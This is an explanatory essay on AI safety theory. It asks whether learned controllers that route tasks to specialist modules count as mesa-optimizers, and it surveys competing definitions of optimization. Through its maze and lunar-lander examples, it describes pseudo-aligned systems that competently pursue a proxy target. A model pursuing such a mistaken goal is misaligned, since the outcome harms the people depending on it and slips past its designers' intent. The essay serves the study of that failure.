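# Does a learned controller that configures specialist modules count as a mesa-optimizer?

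## Mesa-optimizers and controllers of specialist modules

A mesa-optimizer, a concept from AI safety research, is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, with an objective its designers did not write. Engineers choose the criterion used to train a model, but they do not directly choose the criterion, if any, that the trained model uses to select its outputs, and the two can differ.

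In many AI systems, a learned controller chooses which specialist module runs next, with what settings and for how long. The modules might be a robot's motor skills, a route planner or language models. The controller could be an optimizer, or it could have only learned which module suits which job. Whether it counts as an optimizer depends partly on what "optimizer" means and partly on which part of the system one applies the word to.

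The question also arises for the human brain. The multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions, becomes active in many kinds of difficult task. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* links it to solving novel problems, which suggests a general problem solver. But *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* introduces it with the idea of a control structure that selects and assembles each step of thought, which sounds more like a router.

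### What makes a trained model an optimizer

Nobody sets the parameters of a neural network by hand. Engineers pick an objective function and a learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, which nudges the parameters again and again in whatever direction improves the score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the base objective is generally the expected total reward. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the behavior they produce, training looks for

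$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right].$$

The formula scores the network's behavior. Apart from coarse pressures, such as a penalty on large weights, the score does not depend on how the network produces that behavior, so a network that relies on rules of thumb can score the same as one that plans ahead.

The 2019 definition separates these two networks. An optimizer, for Hubinger and colleagues, is a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that a base optimizer has found. (They chose *mesa* as the opposite of *meta*: a meta-optimizer sits one level above the base optimizer, a mesa-optimizer one level below.) The definition breaks into four conditions:

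1. Something inside the system searches. It goes through alternatives and keeps some over others.
2. There is a space of candidates to search. Single outputs qualify, and so do whole plans or strategies.
3. The system contains an explicit representation of the objective that does the scoring.
4. Training produced the optimizer. A programmer who writes a route planner has made an optimizer, but not a mesa-optimizer.

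A bottle cap is not an optimizer under the definition. It reliably holds water in the bottle, but it runs no search. A human designer did the searching earlier, by considering possible tools for the job. Most image classifiers are similar, in that training optimized them heavily for low error, but they classify without optimizing anything. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not on how well it performs.

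In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Hubinger explained why the definition depends on a model's internals. A model with an internal objective and a model with a collection of heuristics may be indistinguishable on the training data, yet they can behave very differently in new situations. To estimate which one gradient descent is more likely to produce, a researcher needs to know what each looks like inside, for example how simple it is. But this makes the definition hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it would be difficult to establish whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because tools for reading neural networks are limited and "optimizer" has no precise general definition. Other researchers dispute whether search and an explicit objective are the right tests.

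The name of a program's component may not match what it does. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, described a maze program that stores the length of its path in a variable named as its utility. A function named as its maximizer actually minimizes that variable, so the program finds the shortest route. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one the names suggest. Engineers also name the parts of modular systems, and a module can plan even if it is called a "router" rather than a "planner", or fail to plan despite being called a "planner".

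It is unclear whether a system meets the condition that training produced the optimizer if its search is hand-written and only its objective is learned. Some chess and Go programs, for example, have combined a hand-written tree search with learned judgments about which positions are good. In one part of their paper, Hubinger and colleagues treat this kind of built-in search as an alternative to mesa-optimization that might make training less likely to produce a mesa-optimizer. In another part, they discuss it as a way to specify or train the mesa-objective directly, which suggests that a hand-written search with a learned objective would count as a mesa-optimizer. They do not settle which reading is right. The question matters a lot for modular systems because their designers often write the search and train the rest.

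Hubinger and colleagues also clarify that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, considered as an algorithm that optimizes, and not to a subsystem or small agent that has emerged inside it. "The whole" is clear for a single network, but for a controller with twenty modules it could mean either the controller's own network or the controller together with everything it can call. One of these may count as a mesa-optimizer when the other does not.

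The nearest case in the 2019 paper is Comprehensive AI Services, a picture of AI development in which services build further services, down to a final one that performs some task. An intermediate service could be a mesa-optimizer relative to the service that built it while also optimizing the service it builds. A controller mostly calls existing modules rather than building new ones, so the same conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

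### Mesa-objective, behavioral objective and pseudo-alignment

A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among candidates. Programmers do not specify this criterion; training happens to find one that produces good performance. A model that does not search has no mesa-objective.

A system's behavioral objective is the one it appears to pursue, judging by its behavior alone. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as the reward function that a perfect form of inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's observed actions. This description helps more with defining the objective than with measuring it because, as they note, behavior generally does not determine a unique reward function. Anything has a behavioral objective in a trivial, uninformative sense. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximizes the function that equals 1 when the cap does what it actually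 does and 0 otherwise.

Some systems clearly behave as if they have a goal but may not represent one internally. On AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level and clearly behaved as if trying to win. He guessed that they relied on many heuristics and not much search, so that winning was their behavioral objective but not a coherent mesa-objective. Filan suggested the thermostat as a simpler example. Hubinger accepted it with some hesitation, because a thermostat is so simple that even its behavioral objective is debatable. Controllers of modules raise the same difficulty, because a system that sends each task to the right specialist will look purposeful whether or not anything in it represents a purpose.

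Pseudo-alignment is the failure that made these distinctions seem worth drawing. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned when its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably on data it may meet later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective is

$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches a door, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

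During training, that is equivalent to

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reaches something red, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

No training score can favor one over the other. Suppose the agent is then tested in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it reliably navigates to the blue door, it is robustly aligned, at least under this change. If it reliably navigates to the red objects, it is pseudo-aligned, because it has kept its skill at mazes but applies it to the wrong target. It might also navigate poorly and reach neither, which is a problem of competence rather than pseudo-alignment.

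Taken literally, the 2019 paper's definition of pseudo-alignment covers only models that have a mesa-objective. A controller that does no search therefore cannot be pseudo-aligned in this sense, even if it heads for the red object every time.

### The parts of a controller

Take a system with modules $m_1, \dots, m_k$ in a situation $s$, meaning whatever information the controller has to go on: a camera image, a board position, the record of a task so far. The controller has a choice rule

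$$\pi(m, c \mid s),$$

which gives the probability of running module $m$ with settings $c$. The chosen module then performs its own computation, perhaps taking many actions in the world, until a stopping rule $\beta$ ends its turn. By then the situation has changed to $s'$, and the controller applies the choice rule again.

Reinforcement learning has a standard formalism for this loop, the options framework, in which an "option" is a module bundled with its own stopping rule. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes how a controller policy picks an option, gives it control, and regains control only when the option's termination function fires. For the controller, one step is the module's entire run, and the reward for that step is the sum of the rewards earned during the run. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), the active option selects an action at every time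 step, while the policy above it makes a new selection only after the previous option has ended. Some options are also available only in certain states, which limits the controller's choices.

Systems made of language models have the same parts, and their controller is usually called an orchestrator. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) gives a simple example for planning problems written in a formal language called PDDL. Its orchestrator takes the current state and returns the name of one of 21 agents. An earlier version of the system prompted a large general-purpose model to make this choice at every step. The newer version trains a policy to make it, using runs that ended in a plan a verifier accepted. Training treats each pair of state and agent in those runs as an example of a correct choice.

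A controller's settings can include much more than a module's name. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator specifies a subgoal, selected context, tools and an execution budget for each new sub-agent. The sub-agent works until it submits a result, and the orchestrator then either delegates again or gives its final answer. The module's turn and the whole task therefore have separate stopping rules.

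A controller can also be far simpler. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) describes a commercial service that picks an AI model for each request, using a classifier that scores the request's complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context.

### Where a search or an objective could sit

The most direct possibility is a search in the controller itself. *Composing Diverse Policies for Temporally Extended Tasks* (2019) gives a clear specimen. For each module that can operate in the current state, its controller uses a model of the dynamics, $D_m$, to predict where $n$ steps of that module would lead. It scores the predicted state with a goal function $G$ and runs the winner:

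$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; G\big(D_m^{\,n}(s)\big).$$

The controller contains candidates, a way to compare them and an explicit objective. It is not a textbook mesa-optimizer, because its designers wrote the selection rule.

A controller that stores a table from situations to modules is at the other extreme. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. A system whose controller maps the situation straight to a module choice, without comparing alternative plans, has a control-only architecture. Cloudflare's router seems to belong near this end, because its classifier's scores describe the request, not the predicted result of sending it to each model. Most learned controllers are harder to place, because $\pi(m, c \mid s)$ only gives the probability of each choice in a given situation. A network could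 compute the same probabilities by recognizing a familiar pattern or by looking several steps ahead.

The search could instead happen in a module. If a controller calls a chess engine, the system contains an optimizer, but we can't infer from this how the controller decided to call it. The objective and the search may even be in different parts of the system. When an orchestrator writes a subgoal and hands it to a sub-agent that plans, the objective comes from the controller and the search runs in the module. Inspecting only the controller would miss the search, and inspecting only the module would miss where the objective came from.

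Search can also happen in a third place, during training, where it is easy to mistake for search by the controller. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only the orchestrator's parameters and treats the agents that carry out the work as a frozen part of the environment. Its base objective rewards task performance and complete, executable plans, and penalizes cost. During training, the method branches over alternative orchestration decisions and compares their outcomes. This is plainly search under an explicit objective, but the base optimizer performs it. The trained orchestrator might have learned to compare options itself, or it might have learned only to produce the kinds of decisions that did well in training. It does write plans when it runs, but it could write a plan without comparing alternatives.

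Hubinger and colleagues have a toy model of how optimization work divides between training and the trained model. They measure the work in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Suppose the environment comes in $N$ varieties, each needing its own policy, and training has $P$ bits to spend. Building a model that can do $x$ bits of search when it runs costs $f(x)$ of them, and training spreads the remainder over all $N$ varieties. Each variety then receives

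$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

One more bit of run-time search is worth having as long as the training effort it requires, $f'(x)$, is below $N$. If that bit requires 100 bits of training effort, it is worth having across 1,000 varieties but not across 10. By this reasoning, a controller that faces very diverse tasks is under more pressure to become a searcher. But Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that search built in elsewhere weakens this pressure, so a controller that can use a good planner may gain little from learning to search itself. They acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and it does not show what any particular controller has learned.

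Finally, the whole system may perform a search that none of its parts performs alone. Suppose a controller follows a fixed routine of calling one module to propose a plan and another to score it, repeating until the score is high enough. The controller doesn't compare plans, the proposer produces one plan per call, and the scorer never generates an alternative. Together they generate candidates and select one by an explicit criterion, so the loop is an optimizer even though the controller, examined alone, only dispatches calls.

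## Whether optimization requires search and an explicit objective

*Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the problem, acknowledges that an exact definition of optimization has been hard to find, even though people tend to feel they recognize it when they see it. Definitions differ on whether an optimizer must compare alternatives, whether it must contain its goal in some readable form, and whether its internal workings matter at all. Whether a controller of modules counts as an optimizer can therefore depend on the definition used.

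### The case for search

Hubinger and colleagues had a practical reason to require an explicit objective. The requirement rules out trivial objectives, like the bottle cap's, that anyone can attribute to an object after the fact. If a system uses an objective to score candidates, that objective is part of its mechanism, so a researcher who inspects the network could in principle find it.

On AXRP, Hubinger explained that search makes this objective important because the criterion a model uses to select from a large space of options has a great deal of influence over the result. He also expects training to produce search fairly often, because search is relatively simple and generalizes well. The 2019 paper gives the example of a long maze, where listing every turn of the route takes a lot of information but a general path-finding algorithm is short. Training that favors short programs might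 therefore find a general maze solver even if it only ever sees one maze.

An explicit objective also gives us a basis for predicting behavior in new situations. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so it should keep pursuing that objective when conditions change. But if a controller has only learned to call the route planner whenever there is a map on the screen, we can't predict from that rule what it will do when the map is missing.

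Hubinger and colleagues are less sure of the link between search and objectives than their definition suggests. They write in a footnote that their ultimate worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

There are good reasons to doubt that search is sufficient for optimization. A search runs on the system's own model of the world, and as one commenter on Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* pointed out, a system with a wrong model may search for good plans and still optimize nothing in its environment. A network could also run a small search as one step of a longer computation, for example to fit a line to some numbers, without that search's criterion governing what the network finally does. The word "search"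 can also be applied very broadly. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* observes that an attention layer, the part of a language model that weights earlier inputs by relevance, could technically count as a search, but considers this an unhelpful way to think about language models.

### Steering without search

The more contested question is whether optimization requires search. Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the 2019 definition. He argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process and that the definition covers only one.

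A selection process can produce any candidate, evaluate it, and then try another. Only the final output matters. Demski's standard example is simulated annealing, which makes repeated random changes to a candidate solution and gradually settles on a good one. A control process gets a single attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its course as it flies, and each adjustment affects which adjustments are possible later.

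Whether a controller can perform selection depends on what its modules do. If a module only returns a draft or a prediction, the controller can call several modules and keep the best result, which is selection. If a module moves a robot's arm or sends an email, even a test run changes the world, and the controller can only adjust what it does next.

Demski compares five devices:

| Device | Senses and responds | Represents a target | Searches |
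|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, a set temperature | No |
| Plant | Yes | Not apparently | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes, within a simple model of the world | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition. Of the other examples, the missile is the hardest to exclude. Demski supposes, without being certain, that it tracks its target in a simple world model and calculates its course from formulas. If so, it reasons about how to reach an objective that it represents, but it still has no mesa-objective in the 2019 sense because it doesn't compare alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues describe plants as carrying out heuristics that evolution selected, without trying to achieve anything, while Demski sees them as relatively agentic because they achieve complicated goals in complicated environments.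 He thinks systems become agent-like somewhere below the chess program's level, though he doesn't claim that there is one true place to draw the line.

The chess program is also a controller, since its moves in a real game count and it cannot take them back. It steers the game by running a search before each move. Demski notes that its success can therefore be measured by how good its chosen moves are according to its own model, or by how well it does against a real opponent. Control can also be nested inside search. A search algorithm has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, which is a control problem because each evaluation takes time.

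Demski tried several ways of making the distinction between selection and control exact, and found counterexamples to each. One proposal was that selection gets perfect feedback on every option and control does not. But a chess program selects moves using only rough estimates of how good they are, and a thermostat with perfect temperature readings would still be a control system. Another proposal was that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. But evolution is a selection process, and it works on living populations as it goes. He eventually suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, with some systems best viewed both ways.

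In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski applied the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to help it achieve an objective. A mesa-controller steers effectively toward an objective by any means, such as search, thermostat-like correction or a memorized set of successful actions. His main argument for the wider term is that a mesa-searcher and a mesa-controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective at reaching a bad outcome, whatever algorithm each runs.

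Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that this definition covers any highly competent policy. He preferred to say "competent policy" and then add, where it applies, that the policy searches or learns. His objection is strong for systems of modules. A router that sends legal questions to a legal model and arithmetic to a calculator is competent, but calling it a mesa-controller adds nothing.

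Demski responded that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic. A question-answering system concerned only with its current answer does not systematically steer the world, even if its answers are bad. This requirement would exclude the router, which handles each request separately. It would include a controller that runs a resource-intensive module now because the result makes a better module usable three steps later. Demski admits that he isn't sure how to define "totally myopic". The requirement is also hard to apply by observing behavior. A controller trained on whole-task rewards can learn to run the resource-intensive module in response to the present situation alone, which would look farsighted even though the controller never computes the later benefit.

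### Returning to the target after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* gives a more precise behavioral criterion. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any starting configuration in a broad set, called the basin of attraction, toward a smaller set of target configurations, and that keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

His simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two. It holds an estimate $x$ and repeatedly moves it in whatever direction reduces $(x^2-2)^2$:

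$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2).$$

The estimate starts at 1, moves to 1.004, and eventually settles at about 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at about 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference. The basin has edges, as Flint says all basins do. Overwriting the estimate with −1 sends it to the negative root, and overwriting it with 30 makes it grow without limit.

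Under Flint's definition, billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify because it stays in its new orbit after a push, and a bottle cap doesn't qualify because nothing brings back a water molecule that gets outside the bottle. A growing tree does qualify, because it keeps growing toward its full size after losing a branch. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, and adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers lets the system overcome many more disturbances.

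This criterion avoids part of Ngo's objection. A network that identifies faces in photographs may be extremely competent, but Flint does not count it as an optimizing system, because it does not push anything back toward a target. The drawback is that very simple physical systems qualify as optimizing systems. Flint also does not specify how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be.

In a modular delivery robot, the disturbance might be someone moving a parcel while the robot is reaching for it. The controller might detect the change and call the navigation module again, or the grasping module might correct its own reach while the controller does nothing. The system recovers in both cases, and Flint's definition treats them alike because it applies to the whole physical system rather than to a part.

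Flint is skeptical about singling out one part of a system as the optimizer. A person working to earn money needs a liver, but he thinks that asking whether the liver is the optimizer has no answer in general. He thinks it is better to ask whether the person and their surroundings together form an optimizing system. By the same reasoning, it may be a mistake to ask whether a controller is an optimizer. Flint does allow that some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, divide clearly into a part that optimizes and a part it acts on. Still, an engineer correcting a modular system has to know which network to retrain, and a verdict on the whole system doesn't identify it.

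### Work done in training and work done at run time

Even if search is the right test, it has no obvious boundary. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a continuum that runs from brute-force search to a plain lookup table. Applied to a controller of modules, its stages might look like this:

1. Brute-force search: the controller scores every possible sequence of modules.
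2. Heuristic search: it extends only the sequences that look promising.
3. Structured iteration, as in binary search: it tries a module setting, rules out half the remaining range, and tries again.
4. Direct calculation: it works out the best setting from a formula, as one does in calculus, with no trial values.
5. A decision tree: it checks a few features of the situation and names a module.
6. A lookup table: it finds the situation in a list and reads off the module.

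Demski proposes including all of them. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent bad outcomes, but it leaves the difference between a searcher and a lookup table unexplained.

Trained networks may well sit in the middle of this range. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to explore a tree of moves and relies on heuristics shaped by years of play, including a lot of careful calculation. According to the essay, networks probably learn a similarly messy mixture. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only so many steps before producing an output, and repeating the same search step in many layers would waste space. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that normally combines a network with a hand-written tree search, still had a rating of 3,055 without the search, above the best human players.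 As the essay points out, this doesn't show whether the network simulates moves internally or has very good heuristics.

If networks do work like this, a yes-or-no test for mesa-optimization may be unsuitable. According to the essay, the ability will probably grow gradually from one model to the next, and long-term planning is the part that matters for safety. Some readers thought the essay underestimated networks, citing research suggesting that language models do something close to gradient descent when they learn from examples in a prompt.

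The grandmaster's heuristics contain the results of earlier calculation, and Beren Millidge built a definition around this idea. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he calls optimization direct when a system works out the best response to a situation after meeting it. In simplified notation, with $s$ for the situation, $a$ for an action and $R$ for the criterion, a direct optimizer computes

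$$a^* = \arg\max_a R(s, a).$$

An amortised optimizer learns from situations that already have solutions. Given solved examples $(s_i, a_i)$, training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a network $f$ to reduce its error $L$ on them:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\big(f_\phi(s_i), a_i\big).$$

Given a new situation, the network simply outputs $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. Training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use. Millidge also counts most reinforcement learning without a planner as amortised, because these methods use reward to update the policy during training, not to choose actions afterwards.

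One commenter on the essay gave an example from language models. A developer can optimize directly by having a model write many answers to each question and keeping the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. Alternatively, the developer can train the model until its first answer tends to score well, which amortizes the same search.

The orchestrator that learned to pick among 21 planning agents is close to a pure case of amortised optimization, because the trial and error finished before its training began. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing a model for long computations favors useful heuristics worked out in advance, during training, while penalizing long descriptions favors mesa-optimizers. A router that has to answer in milliseconds is therefore also more likely to rely on amortised optimization.

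Millidge thinks the two kinds of optimizer behave differently in unfamiliar situations. A chess program with tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computation to play well, and with enough computation it can depart arbitrarily far from anything it has done before. An amortised player needs to train on millions of games, and its skill in unfamiliar positions depends on how well it generalizes from them. He infers that amortised systems are more predictable and probably safer. A commenter replied that almost anything can be described as learning a distribution of solutions, so the description alone doesn't show that a system is benign.

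The distinction also allows for mesa-optimizers, which in Millidge's terms are direct optimizers that arise inside amortised ones. He thought powerful ones would be hard to fit into a single pass through a network but could form across several passes if the model can store information and read it later. Many controllers can do this because they see a record of their own earlier module calls. One commenter objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, so a single pass might be enough.

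### An objective separate from knowledge of the world

The guided missile example suggests a definition between the narrow and broad ones. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski considers counting a system as an inner optimizer if it represents its objective separately from its knowledge of the world and combines the two, by search or direct calculation, to decide what to do.

Two delivery robots could have the same modules but different controllers. The first controller has learned a list of rules, such as running the grasping module when a parcel is in reach and the driving module when the robot is holding one. The second stores a destination and a map separately, and uses both to calculate which module to run. Neither controller compares alternative plans. But if the second controller acquires the wrong destination, it will use all its skill to get there.

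The best argument for Demski's middle position is that an objective used in many decisions can make them all go wrong in the same direction. A bad rule in the first controller causes one kind of mistake, and there is little reason to expect the controller's other mistakes to serve the same end. With a separate objective, training can also improve a system's knowledge of the world while leaving a bad goal unchanged. Demski thinks this definition might be the easiest to build a theory on, although he still wants to prevent misaligned mesa-controllers in general.

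One commenter disagreed that systematic misalignment requires an explicit objective. A system can learn early strategies that have a goal built in, and may keep extending them without revising the goal. A single value could also be spread over many interlocking heuristics that together have the same effect as an explicit objective. Someone looking for a separate objective would then miss it.

It is also unclear what makes an objective explicit. Flint's square-root program has a line that calculates $(x^2-2)^2$, but the program never uses the result because its updates depend only on the slope. Without that line, the program would produce the same estimates, but its objective would no longer be written anywhere. Someone who knows calculus could still recover the objective from the update rule. A workable standard is to call an objective explicit if someone can work it out fairly directly from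 the mechanism, without running the system to see where it ends up.

Another proposal drops the requirement of an internal objective. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as having a goal when doing so helps predict its behavior. The proposal appeals partly because it covers systems that competently pursue the wrong target through heuristics alone. Its supporters also doubt that people store an explicit objective, although people were supposed to be the model case of mesa-optimizers. Hubinger's argument on AXRP for looking at internals counts against this proposal, because the intentional stance doesn't specify any internal structure.

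Vladimir Mikulik, who wrote the 2019 paper with Hubinger and others, was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but not the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion used to select it in training. This difference can exist under any account of goals, including the intentional stance, and can lead to very bad outcomes whether or not the system searches.

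Mikulik is right that the gap is the more basic concern, but the remedy still depends on the mechanism. If a controller stores its objective, researchers can try to find and check it. But searching for a stored objective will reveal nothing if the controller's apparent goal is only a pattern in its responses, even when that pattern is dangerous.

### Five modules and six steps

For example, suppose a controller has five modules and a task takes six module runs, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible sequences. A brute-force search predicts the result of every sequence and picks the best. A smaller search might build up sequences one module at a time and keep only the ten best at each step, so that it scores $5 + 25 + 4 \times 50 = 230$ partial or complete sequences.

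A control-only policy scores each of the five modules, runs the one with the highest score, and then rescores all five in the new situation. By the end of the task, it has produced 30 scores but only one sequence of modules, so it never compares alternative sequences.

However, the number of scores doesn't distinguish search from control. The hand-written robot controller described earlier also produces 30 scores over six steps with five modules. It performs a search, though a shallow one, because each score evaluates the state it predicts a module would lead to.

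A control-only policy can even match the brute-force searcher's choices. Suppose its score for module $m$ in situation $s$ is an accurate estimate of the total reward from running $m$ and choosing as well as possible afterwards. If each module's result is predictable, such scores satisfy

$$Q(s, m) = r(s, m) + \max_{m'} Q(s', m'),$$

where $r(s,m)$ is the reward during the module's run and $s'$ is the situation it leaves behind. Taking the highest score six times then produces a sequence as good as any of the 15,625. Training has already put the value of the later steps into the scores. A difference appears when the scores are wrong, for example because one module has stopped working properly. A searcher whose model includes the fault can find a way around it, while the control-only policy keeps using its old scores until something retrains it.

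Taking the highest of five scores counts as a search under the literal wording of the 2019 definition, because it chooses between five alternatives by their scores. But an ordinary image classifier also picks the label with the highest score, so if picking the maximum were enough, the definition would include one of its own examples of a non-optimizer.

What the scores measure matters more. In a policy that learned to imitate successful choices, a high score for the grasping module means only that the policy is likely to choose it, and is not a prediction about the world. The $Q$ scores above are a harder case, because they estimate future reward and so resemble an objective. But if a network learned these estimates in training and produces them from the current situation without predicting what each module would lead to, the controller still has a control-only architecture.

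The same scores can come from a search. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a tree search into the calculation of its $Q$ scores. Choosing the highest score is as trivial in TreeQN as in any other network, but TreeQN has already compared possible futures to compute those scores. We therefore can't tell whether a controller searches just from the five scores it outputs.

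### Tests for a controller

Even a precise definition might not help anyone classify a real system, so *Defining optimization* also calls for practical methods of detection. Four tests cover most of the points on which the definitions differ. Each applies both to the controller's network alone and to the controller together with its modules.

1. Does the controller represent what several choices would lead to before it commits to one, and does comparing them determine its choice? A researcher can alter one of the predicted outcomes inside the network and see whether the controller picks a different module. Passing this test is evidence of search.

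2. Does the controller hold an objective that is separate from its knowledge of the world? If it does, changing the objective should redirect its choices in many different situations without making it less skillful. The guided missile would pass this test even if it never searches.

3. Does the system still reach the same result after a disturbance, and does the controller choose modules for effects that last beyond their own run? These are the marks of Flint's optimizing systems and Demski's non-myopic mesa-controllers. A system can pass on heuristics alone.

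4. Does the controller make better choices when it has more time to compute, with no further training? A direct optimizer usually should, because it can examine more options. A purely amortised controller has nothing to do with the extra time.

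## The simplest controllers, from if-statements to expert routers

A list of if-statements and the router that picks "experts" inside many large language models are both controllers whose choice rule fits in a few lines. Neither compares plans. Researchers still disagree about whether the if-statements amount to an objective. The router makes hundreds of choices for every word but has no apparent goal.

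### The switch-case agent

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Matthew Barnett described an agent whose outer program is a switch statement, which runs different code in different cases:

```
repeat:
    s = the state indicated by the latest observation
    if s is 1: carry out action sequence 1
    if s is 2: carry out action sequence 2
    ...
```

The if-statements are the controller, and the action sequences are its modules. The loop never generates or scores alternatives. Barnett wanted to show that training could produce an agent like this that competently does the wrong thing.

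His example uses Lunar Lander, a simple simulated game in which an agent fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down on a landing pad. Suppose the pad is always red during training. What really makes a patch of ground the pad is a pair of flags around it, but an agent could do well in training by learning rules about color:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
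| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

Unequal thrust pushes the craft toward the red ground, and weaker, equal thrust lets it descend. If the pad is now blue and a nearby crater is red, the same rules take the craft smoothly down into the crater.

This resembles the red-door maze, except that the lander has no mesa-objective that could be wrong. Barnett points out that it is anthropomorphic to say the lander mistook the crater for the pad, because it correctly detected where the red ground was. More knowledge of the world therefore wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, since a sharper camera would only help the lander hit the crater more accurately.

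A three-rule lander is not very worrying, so Barnett imagined a much more capable agent with the same outer loop. Its branches call powerful subroutines, such as a theorem prover or a planner that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines run searches. Barnett saw no fundamental limit to how competent this agent could become, since its subroutines can be as complex as we like. But it could still fail as the lander does, because its if-statements could call the route planner when the situation required something else, even if the planner itself worked perfectly.

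### Whether the switch sets an objective

Hubinger replied that Barnett had described an ordinary optimizer whose objective depends on a switch. If $S_1, S_2, \dots$ are the sets of situations that trigger each branch, and $\tau$ is what the agent does and what results from it, the objective would be

$$O(\tau \mid s) = \begin{cases} u_1(\tau) & \text{if } s \in S_1 \\ u_2(\tau) & \text{if } s \in S_2 \\ \;\;\vdots \end{cases}$$

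Hubinger considered piecewise objectives like this quite natural. He also thought researchers who inspect networks could handle them, because a fixed switch is easy to understand and most of the difficult work happens in the optimization. He was more concerned about systems in which the optimization and the switch change each other, possibly through many layers. He suspected that humans work this way.

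Barnett answered with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say that this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in heads-worlds and a lawyer in tails-worlds, but it is simpler to say that they follow a conditional instruction. We could also say that a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its source code makes it display, but Barnett's point is that such an objective only restates the program. He also objected on practical grounds that if we try to find dangerous goals by looking for a search and its objective, we would miss the lander's problem, particularly if the if-statements were nested and part of a larger loop.

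Who is right depends on what goes into $u_1$, $u_2$ and the rest. Suppose one branch calls the route planner, and its $u$ is the negative of the travel time to Paris. From this objective we can predict that the agent will take another road if a bridge closes, which we couldn't predict from the if-statements alone. For the lander's first branch, $u$ might equal 1 if the thrusters run at 45% and 50%, and 0 otherwise. This is the bottle cap's trivial objective again, with a separate copy for each branch, and we can't use it to predict anything beyond what is already in the table.

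The lander does have a more useful objective than a piecewise one, which is to minimize its distance to red ground. This objective is shorter than the table, and it correctly predicts both the landing in the crater and the lander's correction after a gust of wind. But it fails to predict what happens if someone swaps the wires to the two thrusters. The table would then push the craft away from red ground, while a searcher that learned of the fault could swap the settings to compensate. The lander also wouldn't look for red ground if none were in view, because no rule covers that case. The objective is therefore a good summary of the lander's behavior only in conditions where its rules happen to work.

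The piecewise formula also doesn't rank one case against another. A single optimizer with a complicated objective covering all the cases might try to influence which one applies, for instance by rigging the coin to land on the side with the easier career. A switch-case agent, which only dispatches to one of several optimizers, has no such tendency, even if every branch contains a strong planner, because nothing compares the branches.

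Another commenter argued that a branch that searches makes the whole agent an optimizer. The commenter's example was an agent that cries when in pain, approaches an attractive mate when it sees one, and otherwise searches for the action that leads to the most expected grandchildren. Removing the first two rules would hardly change how we would describe it. Barnett replied that his agent does contain searches, but that they are not the source of the misalignment. The commenter then withdrew the objection because they had thought Barnett meant agents with no search anywhere.

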